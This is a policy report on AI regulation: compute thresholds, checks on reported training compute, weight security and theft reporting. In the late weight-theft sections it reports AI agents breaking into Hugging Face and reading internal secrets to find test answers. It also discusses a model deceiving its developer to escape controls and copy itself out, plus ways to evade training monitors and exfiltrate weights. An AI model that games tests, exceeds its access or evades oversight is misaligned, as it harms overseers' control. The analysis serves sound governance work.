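Capability tests come closest to measuring what the law is meant to regulate. If a statute applied to every model scoring above 90% on a biology exam, it would cover a capable distilled model and exclude a large model that performs poorly. But the developer would learn whether the law applied only after training, when a thief could already have stolen the weights, and it could train the model to score 89%. It is harder to fake low training compute without making the model less capable. Tests therefore work better as a second stage, for models that a government already knows about.

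Researchers sometimes propose using *effective compute*, which multiplies the number of training operations by the efficiency of the training methods. This would correct for progress in those methods if that progress could be measured. Epoch AI's estimates of the efficiency gain range from twofold to fiftyfold a year, so two officials acting in good faith could disagree by a factor of 25 after one year.

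A spending test can register a developer's growth even when training compute falls, as the GPT-5 case shows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the training compute of its main model fell. The FRONTIER Act's test counts money for development, training, modification, security and evaluation, so a company moves closer to regulation when it spends more on safety. This effect is slightly perverse, though it could matter only to a company near the $1 billion or $10 billion threshold.

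Designating individual models is the natural way to cover those that a compute threshold misses, and Erben and colleagues argue that the EU threshold needn't be perfect because the Commission can do this. But designation raises the same concern as the Fable 5 order, that officials could single out a company the government dislikes. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that danger.

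Duties on a whole company would cover its small models and its internal ones, and wouldn't require anyone to decide where one model ends and the next begins. The American laws partly take this approach, since their heavier duties depend on the developer's size, but they apply only to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 FLOP. A company with $20 billion in revenue that only distilled other people's models wouldn't be covered. Removing the compute condition for companies that spend enough on AI would close that gap. Compute could still be used to give governments early notice of large training runs, which is what it does best. Governments could also have a limited power to designate small developers for oversight if their models test as dangerous.

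### A threshold that can only go up

The Under Secretary could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them. The US House of Representatives text would also require the Under Secretary to publish a review of them at least every two years. Each threshold is supposed to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, and the Under Secretary must consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency".

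Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the compute threshold, because it lets smaller companies reach it, but more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they make smaller training runs dangerous. An Under Secretary who found that the effect of better algorithms was larger could publish that conclusion but couldn't lower the threshold.

The bill's definitions make such a finding unlikely anyway. They limit catastrophic risk to risks from a *frontier* model, which is a model above the threshold. A distilled model below the threshold that could help someone make a weapon therefore presents no catastrophic risk under the bill. A review that follows the definitions cannot find that the threshold covers too few models, though it can find that it covers too many. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power has the same gap, because it depends on an "imminent catastrophic risk".

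A reasonable argument for the clause is that it stops an agency from extending its own authority to start-ups and universities without a vote in Congress, and lets companies plan around a threshold that won't fall. But Congress may take years to amend a law, and the compute needed for a given ability may fall tenfold in a single year. Raising the threshold would also be hard to undo. If an Under Secretary raised it to 10^27 and then learned that models at 5 × 10^26 were dangerous, the bill gives no clear power to lower it again. A careful official would therefore hesitate to raise it even with good reason.

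Congress could keep most of the protection for small firms by allowing the compute threshold to be lowered only to a fixed floor, such as 10^25 FLOP, and leaving the revenue and spending tests in place. It would also have to define catastrophic risk without reference to the threshold, or reviewers still could not count the danger from models below it.

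## How a reported compute figure could be checked

Wherever a legislature sets a compute threshold, the developer calculates its own training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules in Europe, the United States and Britain and found no independent technical check on the compute figures companies report.

Suppose a company tells a regulator that it trained its new model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the American threshold. That report could mislead in three ways. The true figure could be 1.4 × 10^26. The company could have reported this run correctly but left out a second, larger one. Or it could have reported every run correctly but sold a model from a different run than the one it named. Evidence that settles one of these questions may not help with the others.

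Ansari used published research to rate 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling AI hardware on a scale from usable now to speculative. The last column of the table uses those ratings where they exist.

| Evidence | Is the number right? | Did the company report every run? | Is this the reported model? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company records and invoices | Yes, within a margin | No | Partly | Usable now |
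| Cloud providers' records | Roughly | Only on that provider's machines | No | Usable now |
| Chip sales and registries | Upper limit only | Helps, by showing which chips to ask about | No | Needs engineering work |
| Power use | Very roughly | Helps at large sites | No | Usable now for crude detection |
| Whistleblowers | Sometimes | Yes, if someone talks | Sometimes | Not rated |
| Meters in the chips | Upper limit only | Only on chips that have them | No | Needs research |
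| Stored snapshots of training | Yes | Yes, if inspectors know of all the chips | Yes | Needs research |

### Invoices, logs and cloud bills

The simplest check uses records the company already has. Suppose its invoices show that it rented 100,000 chips for 40 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. At full speed they could have done 3.5 × 10^26 operations, so the reported 9 × 10^25 implies that they ran at 26% of their peak. If the logs show 40%, the total was about 1.4 × 10^26, and the company would have to explain the difference. Invoices can also show that a company stayed below 10^26 operations. If it had rented the same chips for only ten days, they couldn't have done that many even at full speed.

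An auditor can then make a second estimate of the total from the model's size and training data. Honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a third, so an audit won't settle a dispute over a few per cent. But a company that reported half its true figure would need consistent false invoices, logs and data records.

Cloud providers also hold much of this evidence. They already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, to bill customers and detect fraud. They could add up a customer's chip-hours and warn a regulator as the total neared the threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. This might reveal a run that the developer left out of its report. But each provider knows only about its own machines, and a developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider whose records could be compared with its report.

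Chip-hours don't show whether a customer was training a model or running one. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when customers weren't trying to hide it. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are training, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would correctly flag 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others. The flags would be accurate enough to help decide which customers to question, but too unreliable to justify a fine.

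### Looking for runs that nobody reported

To find out whether a company has left a training run out of its report, a government needs to know how many chips exist and who has them. A registry of new chips is feasible because few companies make the essential parts. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If a developer with 300,000 registered chips reported one run on 100,000 of them, officials could ask what the other 200,000 were doing, though they might just have been serving customers.

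Older chips are harder to trace. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements by purpose: keeping monitored data centres within the rules, tracking new chips, or finding hidden chips. They concluded that as data centres got smaller, the search for hidden chips would fail first.

Epoch AI estimates that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to an owner. Many of the rest probably could be too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

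Satellites can identify a data centre with about 10,000 H100-class chips, mainly by its cooling equipment. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis and applies only if nobody is hiding the site. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

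#### Listening to the power supply

Electricity use can also show what kind of work chips are doing. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause about once a second to exchange results, so a data centre's power use rises and falls rhythmically. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's main supply. It detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with false alarms 1% of the time. With the best disguise they tried, training escaped a full day's monitoring in 13% of cases, but in small experiments this disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. They had no measurements from a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

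Experiments on real hardware have so far covered one chip at a time. Many chips report their own power use and temperature. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used such readings to recognise training. But Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that the operator controls the reporting software and could send false readings. They instead clamped a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training from everything else with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it.

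*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that records a GPU's supply current during the work its operator has declared, then flags any later reading that looks different. In a day's test, it caught all 188 hidden bursts of training, typically within three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, sensors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to monitor a sample or demand stronger evidence before acting. The method also failed without warning when the original recording included training, so an inspector would have to supervise that recording closely.

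None of these sensors counts operations. They can detect training at a company that declared none, but they can't show whether a declared run used 9 × 10^25 FLOP or 1.4 × 10^26.

### Proving a run from stored snapshots

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system that would check the number, the list of runs and the origin of the model together. (Chinchilla was a large language model.) It would work like this:

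1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip saves a copy of the weights in that chip's memory. It also records their *hash*, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The developer keeps a *training transcript*, which contains the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model from various stages.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of chip owners, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
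4. The developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for each hash. Inspectors repeat a few short stretches of the training on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results.

A genuine transcript shows how much compute the run used and which weights it produced. A hash without a matching transcript suggests that the company didn't report a run.

Inspectors would need to check only a small number of chips. If 1% of a company's chips hold a snapshot from a secret run, a random sample of 230 chips has a 90% chance of including at least one that does (1 − 0.99^230), however many chips the company owns. Shavit calculated that, for a company with 100,000 chips and a limit of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run that used twice that limit within a month of its end.

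It is hard to tell whether a transcript is genuine. Because of tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic, repeating the same training gives slightly different weights. Inspectors therefore have to accept a near match, which leaves some room for forgery. Shavit left this problem unsolved.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made the first practical attempt at this kind of check. A model does unusually well for a while on text it has just learned from, so each saved copy should do best on the data that the developer says came just before it. Using this test and several others, they caught all the known attacks they tried on small language models. The tests could use as little as 1.3% of the original training compute. But the inspector has to see the data and weights, and nobody has proved that the tests would catch a new kind of forgery.

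*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a way to control the differences between chips so that an auditor can repeat the training. The developer still has to trust the auditor with its weights. The researchers also hadn't yet adapted the method to training across multiple machines, which is how developers train every frontier model.

A *zero-knowledge proof* would avoid that need for trust, because it lets someone prove a statement mathematically without revealing the data behind it. But it is far too slow for a whole training run. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a fairly small image-recognition model. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by proving only changes to a small part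 of a model.

Liang and colleagues' method checks a model's test performance rather than its training. The developer first commits to a fixed set of weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well those weights do on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. This could help an auditor check a company's claims about a model's abilities, but the auditor can't tell from a good score how much compute went into training.

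Simpler tools can link a report to a released model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed statements about how a developer trained a model, tied to the hash of the file it releases. Anyone can check the hash against an open-weight model, but for a closed-weight model, an inspector would have to check it against the file on the developer's servers. The signature proves who made the statement and which file it describes, but the statement could still be false.

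### Meters in the chips

Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations. Ansari considers them a weak defence against a dishonest owner, because they are meant for finding faults and the owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. Tamper-resistant meters exist only as designs. They might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful. Even then, a meter would count the operations used to serve customers as well as those used for training, so inspectors would still need a transcript to find the total for one model.

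Checking a chip's location would be easier. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

### Training spread over many small sites

Most of these methods work best when a developer trains in one large data centre. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, used published experiments to model training spread over many sites, each too small to fall under any registration rule yet proposed. The model predicts that a determined and well-funded developer could exceed both the European and American thresholds this way, at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the run.

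The prediction for 10^26 FLOP is uncertain because it extrapolates about 200-fold from the largest real run of this kind in the study, which used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Rahman also finds the extra cost unattractive at present. A company would be unlikely to spend billions of dollars on inefficient training to avoid notifying a regulator, but it might if the law banned the training.

Rahman recommends several countermeasures that work better together:

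- a chip registry with location checks, because inefficient training needs more chips in total
- rewards for whistleblowers, because many sites need many staff, any of whom could report the operation
- registration rules that count a cluster's memory as well as its speed
- inspections at short notice, since one site may hold evidence of the others
- financial investigations of large, unexplained purchases

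The study rejects limits on internet speed because they would burden everyone, and it questions whether monitoring internet traffic would work. It also cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties resulting from their reports. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting breaches of chip export rules, and Rahman would extend them to reports of unauthorised training.

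### What a regulator needs and what a rival needs

A domestic regulator can order a company to keep records, send an auditor to read them and punish anyone who lies, all without new chips. It could require an executive to sign the compute report, and the company to keep the invoices and logs behind it and file a hash of the final weights. It could also ask cloud providers for their figures, much as BIS planned to collect reports from cluster owners as well as developers.

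The penalty has to be large enough to deter false reporting. A 10% chance of a $1 million fine costs a company $100,000 on average, which a frontier developer could ignore. The EU's fines, which scale with turnover, are a better deterrent. The AI Office could start checking compute notices this way now.

Rival states can't rely on these checks, because a government that wanted to hide a training run could forge the invoices, instruct the auditor and imprison the whistleblower. Its rival needs evidence that would be hard to fake even with a government's help, and the inspected government needs assurance that the inspectors aren't stealing its models.

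*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed to meet both needs. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and send the inspectors a hash of everything that passed. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and have a secure facility check whether the data behind them matched the declared work. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Each side could monitor the parts it didn't trust. Nobody has built the device yet, and it would reveal nothing about a data centre the inspectors didn't know existed.

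Ansari likewise finds that, of the 20 mechanisms, those a treaty would need most are the least developed. But a treaty would need only chips on which tampering leaves marks, as it does on the seals that nuclear inspectors use, not chips that nobody could tamper with. The number of inspectors needed also looks manageable. Shavit estimated that about 232 could monitor ten million chips worldwide for training runs on the scale of 10^25 FLOP, fewer than the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

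Whether a treaty could be verified depends heavily on its limit on training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, would take three days to reach the lowest limit and nearly eight years to reach the highest.

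## What tracking model weights means in practice

A hidden data centre with 10,000 chips might need years to train a frontier model, but it could start running a stolen one within a day. A government that monitors training therefore also has reason to find out who holds the finished weights. "Tracking" weights can refer to any of four duties.

### Four duties with one name

| Duty | What the company does | What the government learns | Example |
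|---|---|---|---|
| Declare who owns or holds the weights | Files a statement and keeps it current | Who is legally responsible for a model, and perhaps who has it | Illinois, owners only, from January 2027 |
| Keep an internal record | Lists every device that stores the weights and everyone who can reach them | Very little unless officials ask | EU Code of Practice |
| Report incidents | Tells officials about theft or unauthorised access | That someone else may have a copy, if the company noticed | FRONTIER Act (not law) |
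| Seek permission | Applies before sending the weights to someone else | Who will receive a copy, before they have it | US export rule dropped in May 2025 |

The ownership statement in the Illinois General Assembly's Act is mostly about the company. A privately held developer must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, and a publicly traded one must name any majority owner. The developer must renew the statement every year, and sooner if ownership of a frontier model changes. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar federal register, with a fine of $10,000 a day for operating a frontier model without a current statement.

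Neither text specifically requires the company to list where its weights are. If a developer rents servers in five countries, copies of its model sit on other companies' machines in all five, but the developer has nothing to update because the owner hasn't changed. President Biden's lapsed order covered possession as well as ownership. The Illinois agency could perhaps add a question about possession, because the Act lets it decide what else the statement must contain.

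The European Commission's Code has the most detailed rules on internal records. Companies that sign it commit to keeping a secure registry of all devices and locations that store unreleased weights, setting up alerts for copying to devices they don't manage, and reviewing who has access at least every six months. A company may use a different method if it achieves the same objective. Signatories describe their security measures to the AI Office but don't routinely send it the registry. These duties end when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and they don't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download.

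Of the four rules, only a permission rule lets a government stop a transfer. The FRONTIER Act has a related but weaker rule. The July text from the US House of Representatives lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so the developer would have to publish a new report on the model's risks by the time of the release, but wouldn't need anyone's approval.

### Why copies are hard to follow

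Anyone who can read the weights can make a perfect copy, then rename it or split it into pieces. The trade publication SecurityWeek points out that the owner may never know about a theft, because copying leaves the original in place.

The size of the weights file makes theft somewhat harder. A model with 10^12 parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. A thief could copy it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second in about 13 minutes. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at 1 megabyte per second, the same theft would take about 12 days, giving security staff much longer to notice.

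*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), treats this size as an advantage for the defender. The methods for building a model are harder to protect. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), observes that a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, while know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Even a perfect record of weights would therefore not show that an engineer had taken the training method to a rival.

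Serving customers reduces the defender's advantage. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, a 1-terabyte model needs at least 13 chips, and in practice probably 16, because servers often hold eight chips each. A developer serving customers from 100,000 such chips would have about 6,250 working copies, plus backups. It would probably spread them over many data centres to find enough electricity and keep replies fast. RAND notes that customers' need for constant online access limits how far a developer can isolate its models.

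Recording all those copies is feasible, since the developer's own software controls which machines load which model. But the registry will list only the copies the developer meant to make.

### Keeping the weights inside

*Access control* limits which people and programs can read the weights. Most staff can do their jobs by sending requests to a model, without access to the weights file. Someone with legitimate access, or a thief using that person's account, could still steal the weights. The EU Code counts AI models among the possible insiders, because a model working as an agent might copy its own weights. It recommends running models in *sandboxes*, environments sealed off from the company's other systems.

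*Encryption* scrambles the file so that a copy is useless without the key. But chips have to unscramble the weights to calculate with them, which exposes them. *Confidential computing* reduces this exposure by keeping the unscrambled weights in a secure enclave that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read.

A thief needs both the encrypted file and the key to run the model, so the key needs protection too. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long and would pass through a 1-megabyte-per-second cap almost instantly. The Code therefore calls on companies to keep keys in a dedicated security chip.

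*Outgoing-traffic limits* work because replies are usually much smaller than models. A token of English text takes about four bytes, so a cap of 1 megabyte per second lets a site send 250,000 tokens per second. A busier site, or one that generates video, needs a higher cap. At 100 megabytes per second, a thief could copy out the 1-terabyte file in under three hours. A thief could also take a different tenth of the file from each of ten sites capped at 1 megabyte per second and finish in 28 hours. Security staff would notice this only if they monitored total traffic across all the sites.

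The cap works better against a thief who copies the file slowly. Someone who used only 1% of the cap to blend in with normal traffic would need more than three years to copy the file, and the model would probably be obsolete by then. A network limit can't stop someone from carrying the file out on a 1-terabyte drive, so the Code also covers portable devices and physical access to data centres.

### Recognising a copy that got out

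A *fingerprint* lets a developer show that a model found elsewhere is a copy of its own. The simplest fingerprint is the file's hash, which identifies only exact copies.

Comparing the weights themselves is more robust. For two models trained separately, the correlation between a million pairs of corresponding weights should be close to zero, typically within about 0.001 (1/√1,000,000). A correlation of 0.9 between a suspect model and the original could not plausibly be a coincidence. A thief can reorder the model's internal units without changing its answers, and the comparison then fails until investigators work out the new order. Investigators also need the suspect model's weights, which a thief who runs the model privately won't hand over.

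Checking a model for a secret trigger, of the kind the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023, requires only the ability to send it requests. Suppose the developer trains its model to answer ten odd prompts with ten particular phrases, and an unrelated model would produce each phrase one time in 1,000. If the ten are independent, the chance that an unrelated model produces all ten is 10^-30. But further training can weaken the triggers, and a thief who discovers them can block those prompts.

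A developer could also mark each copy differently to find out where a leak began. Thirteen yes-or-no marks hidden in the weights give 2^13, or 8,192, combinations, enough to tell 6,250 copies apart. A thief with two copies could compare them and erase the marks that differ.

All of these methods are useful only after someone has found the suspect model.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to work out how much protection weights need. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND sorted attackers into five classes and defined a security level (SL) for each. A company reaches a level if its defences would probably stop that class of attacker.

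| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
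| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The EU Code's minimum is close to SL3. Companies that sign it must set a goal of protecting against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. They must also consider other attackers they expect given what the model can do, so a very capable model might need stronger security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed this chapter of the Code in the summer of 2025, while Meta refused to sign any part of the Code.

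Some companies have given more detail. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on outgoing traffic and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. The controls were meant to stop most attackers, but not state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's security levels and recommends higher levels for models with more dangerous abilities.

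METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers, uses the same level. Under the template, a company would reach SL3 before developing a model that could solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. METR says the template isn't its own recommendation.

Setting a security target doesn't show that the defences work, so the Code calls for frequent simulated attacks, and for regular outside security reviews if the developer lacks in-house expertise. In Illinois, the compliance auditor will be able to check whether a developer followed its own plan for securing weights, but the developer will choose which class of attacker the plan is meant to stop.

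### When a company has to report a theft

Suppose a thief copies a model's weights and the developer finds out on a Monday morning, before anyone has misused them.

| Text | Which weight incidents count | Normal deadline | Must the developer report this theft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days | No |
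| Illinois Act | Same as California | 72 hours | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Any unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | 72 hours | Yes, by Thursday morning |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including exfiltration | Five days | Yes, by Saturday |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gives California's 15-day deadline, and a California State Assembly analysis confirms the injury condition. Illinois lawmakers used the same condition in a Senate amendment filed on 19 May 2026 and kept it in the enacted Act.

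The condition defeats much of the purpose of reporting. If the thief spends six months removing the model's refusals before using it in an attack, officials lose six months in which they could have looked for the copy or warned likely victims. Even after someone is hurt, the developer may not know that the attacker used its model, so it may never have a reason to report.

Illinois also treats a model's escape more strictly than theft by a person. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, that counts as an incident even without any injury. A model that tricked the monitoring system and copied itself out could easily meet that description, but an employee who copied the same file onto a drive would not.

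The FRONTIER Act's wording avoids both problems but could produce many trivial reports. An engineer opening the wrong folder might count as unauthorised access, even if no weights left the company. The company also decides who is authorised, so one that let all its staff read the weights would have fewer incidents to report than a careful rival, despite weaker security. A reporting duty therefore works better alongside a rule that limits access, such as the one in the EU Code.

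The Code covers more than its table entry suggests. Its definition of exfiltration includes unauthorised access to weights in secure storage, and companies must also report breaches they think are reasonably likely to have happened.

### When a copy stops being the same model

A thief, or a customer with a legitimate copy, will often change the weights. The kind of change determines whether the result still counts as the model the government is tracking.

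| Version | Same hash? | Could the owner recognise it? | Is it a frontier model under the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuned | No | Usually, by comparing weights | Yes, on the natural reading |
| Compressed, with each weight rounded to half a byte | No | Usually | Probably |
| Merged with another model | No | Depends on how much of the original remains | Unclear |
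| Distilled into a new model | No | Only if a secret trigger carried over | Only if its own training passed 10^26 FLOP |

The American definitions depend on the compute used to train a model. Compression changes nearly every number in the model's file but not the compute used in training, so the compressed version should still meet them. It is also easier to steal. Under the 1-megabyte-per-second cap, a thief could copy out the 500-gigabyte compressed version in about six days, compared with 12 for the uncompressed model.

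Merging is harder to classify, and neither text mentions it. If a company averages the original's weights with those of a model of the same design that took 10^24 FLOP to train, the result depends on more than 10^26 FLOP of training. The same is true if the original contributes only 1% of each weight, though the merged model may keep almost none of the original's abilities.

It can also be unclear who has to report the loss of a modified copy. A developer might license its weights to a contractor, who fine-tunes them with 10^23 FLOP and then loses the new version. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) would have excluded the original developer when an unaffiliated person modified its model, and would have covered that person only if they met the definition for the modified version. If the contractor counted only its own computation, nobody would have had to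 report the loss, even after a death. Read literally, the exclusion might have exempted a developer from the Act once any outsider had modified its model.

The enacted Act leaves out those sentences without replacing them. The developer is clearly covered because it trained the original model. But it only has to report incidents involving "its" frontier models, and the Act doesn't settle whether the contractor's version is one of them. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap.

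The EU Code addresses versions more directly. Its term "model" can cover many versions, including fine-tuned ones and those with fewer safeguards. But when a company compares its model with an open-weight one to see whether the security duties apply, it considers a single version. A heavily compressed version that had lost enough ability could therefore fall outside the duties while the original stayed covered.

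Some fine-tuning methods store their changes in a small separate file called an *adapter* instead of producing a new full copy of the model. The adapter works only with the original weights. A 1-gigabyte adapter would take about 17 minutes to transfer under the 1-megabyte-per-second cap. A stolen adapter is nearly useless on its own if the original is a closed-weight model, but if anyone can download the original, the thief has the whole modified model.

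A workable registry would therefore track each model's descent as well as its files. Each entry could list the version's hash, the version or versions it came from, what the company changed, and who holds it. Anything made by altering tracked weights, including adapters and merged models, would stay on the registry until tests showed it was no more capable than a model anyone can download. The contractor would have to register its fine-tuned version and report the loss of that version to both the developer and the government. Distilled models would need a separate rule, because their makers can train them without holding a copy of the original weights.

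## The case for and against tracking weights

A registry couldn't recover a stolen copy of a model, even if it covered every altered version. The argument for keeping one is that governments should know in advance who holds the most capable weights and hear of a theft within days. A stolen copy escapes the developer's safeguards and any audit of them, and the loss is permanent because the thief can make backups and pass them on. The developer also has commercial reasons to keep quiet about the theft.

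There is some evidence that companies keep quiet about security breaches. In 2023 a hacker got into a forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the technical details of its models. OpenAI told its employees and board but, because the forum held no customer data, did not tell the public, the FBI or any other authority. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, a Swedish summary of reporting by the New York Times, adds that one manager, Leopold Aschenbrenner, thought the company's security left it open to larger intrusions by foreign states. The hacker didn't reach OpenAI's other systems, and so didn't steal any weights. But OpenAI alone decided whether the government needed to know, and the public found out more than a year later.

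An early report of a theft gives officials time to act, such as by getting software makers to release fixes sooner. The value of that time depends on how long the stolen model stays better than the models anyone can download.

### What thieves have taken so far

The clearest case is still the leak of Meta's LLaMA in March 2023. A list of the researchers who had the weights would have narrowed the search for the leaker, but it wouldn't have recovered the file. That July, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, so it evidently didn't consider the free circulation of such a model a disaster.

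The incidents reported in 2025 and 2026 are less clear, or concern something other than weights. TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes a 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government. Gladstone had heard of one attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which the intruders stole intellectual property. It didn't name the company or say what they stole, so it's unclear whether they took weights.

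In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a report that outsiders had used Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, through a contractor's systems. About 40 companies were allowed to use the model, and a security executive told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. The report concerned use of the model, not possession of its weights.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, they downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents were looking for the answers to a test, but a thief who wanted weights might well start with the same kind of secrets.

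According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), the Financial Times reported in December that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is too low to stop technically advanced states. The report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, according to the Israeli site ynet's account of it, *חשש בארה"ב*.

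This lack of reported thefts is only slightly reassuring. Suppose, as a guess, that developers notice half of all successful thefts and the public hears about 30% of those. Then 85% of thefts never reach the news, and someone who thought there was a 50% chance that one theft had happened should lower that only to about 46% after finding no report of it. A reporting duty would mainly increase the share of noticed thefts that become public, because companies can only notice more thefts by monitoring better.

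News reports often use "theft" for three different losses, and tracking weights helps with only one of them.

| Loss | What the taker gets | Can the developer end it? | Would tracking weights help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole model, to run or retrain | No | Yes, by giving early warning |
| Access | Use of a model on someone else's machines | Yes, by closing the account or the security hole | No |
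| Answers, used for distillation | A different model with some of the same abilities | It can stop further copying, but can't recover the answers | No |

Stolen access can still do a lot of damage. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Attackers instructed it to find targets, break into them and install cryptocurrency-mining software, working for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests. With a real service, though, attackers lose the model once the owner secures it.

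### The American attempt to license transfers

The United States has tried once to control where weights go. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly limited exports of AI chips. The rule also created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations. That threshold counted both pre-training and later training, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*.

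Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains who could have received such weights. Sending them abroad required a licence from BIS, the export-control agency. BIS would normally have refused if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 partner countries. Companies based in those 19 countries could receive weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met set security standards and weren't located in China or another arms-embargoed country. OpenAI could therefore have run a covered model on its own secure servers in Brazil, but BIS would probably have refused to let it give the weights to a Brazilian company.

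The rule also applied to foreign developers, because the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) covers weights produced abroad on chips subject to American export controls, including fine-tuned and compressed versions. An Indian company that trained a covered model on such chips in India would have needed an American licence to pass the weights to another Indian company.

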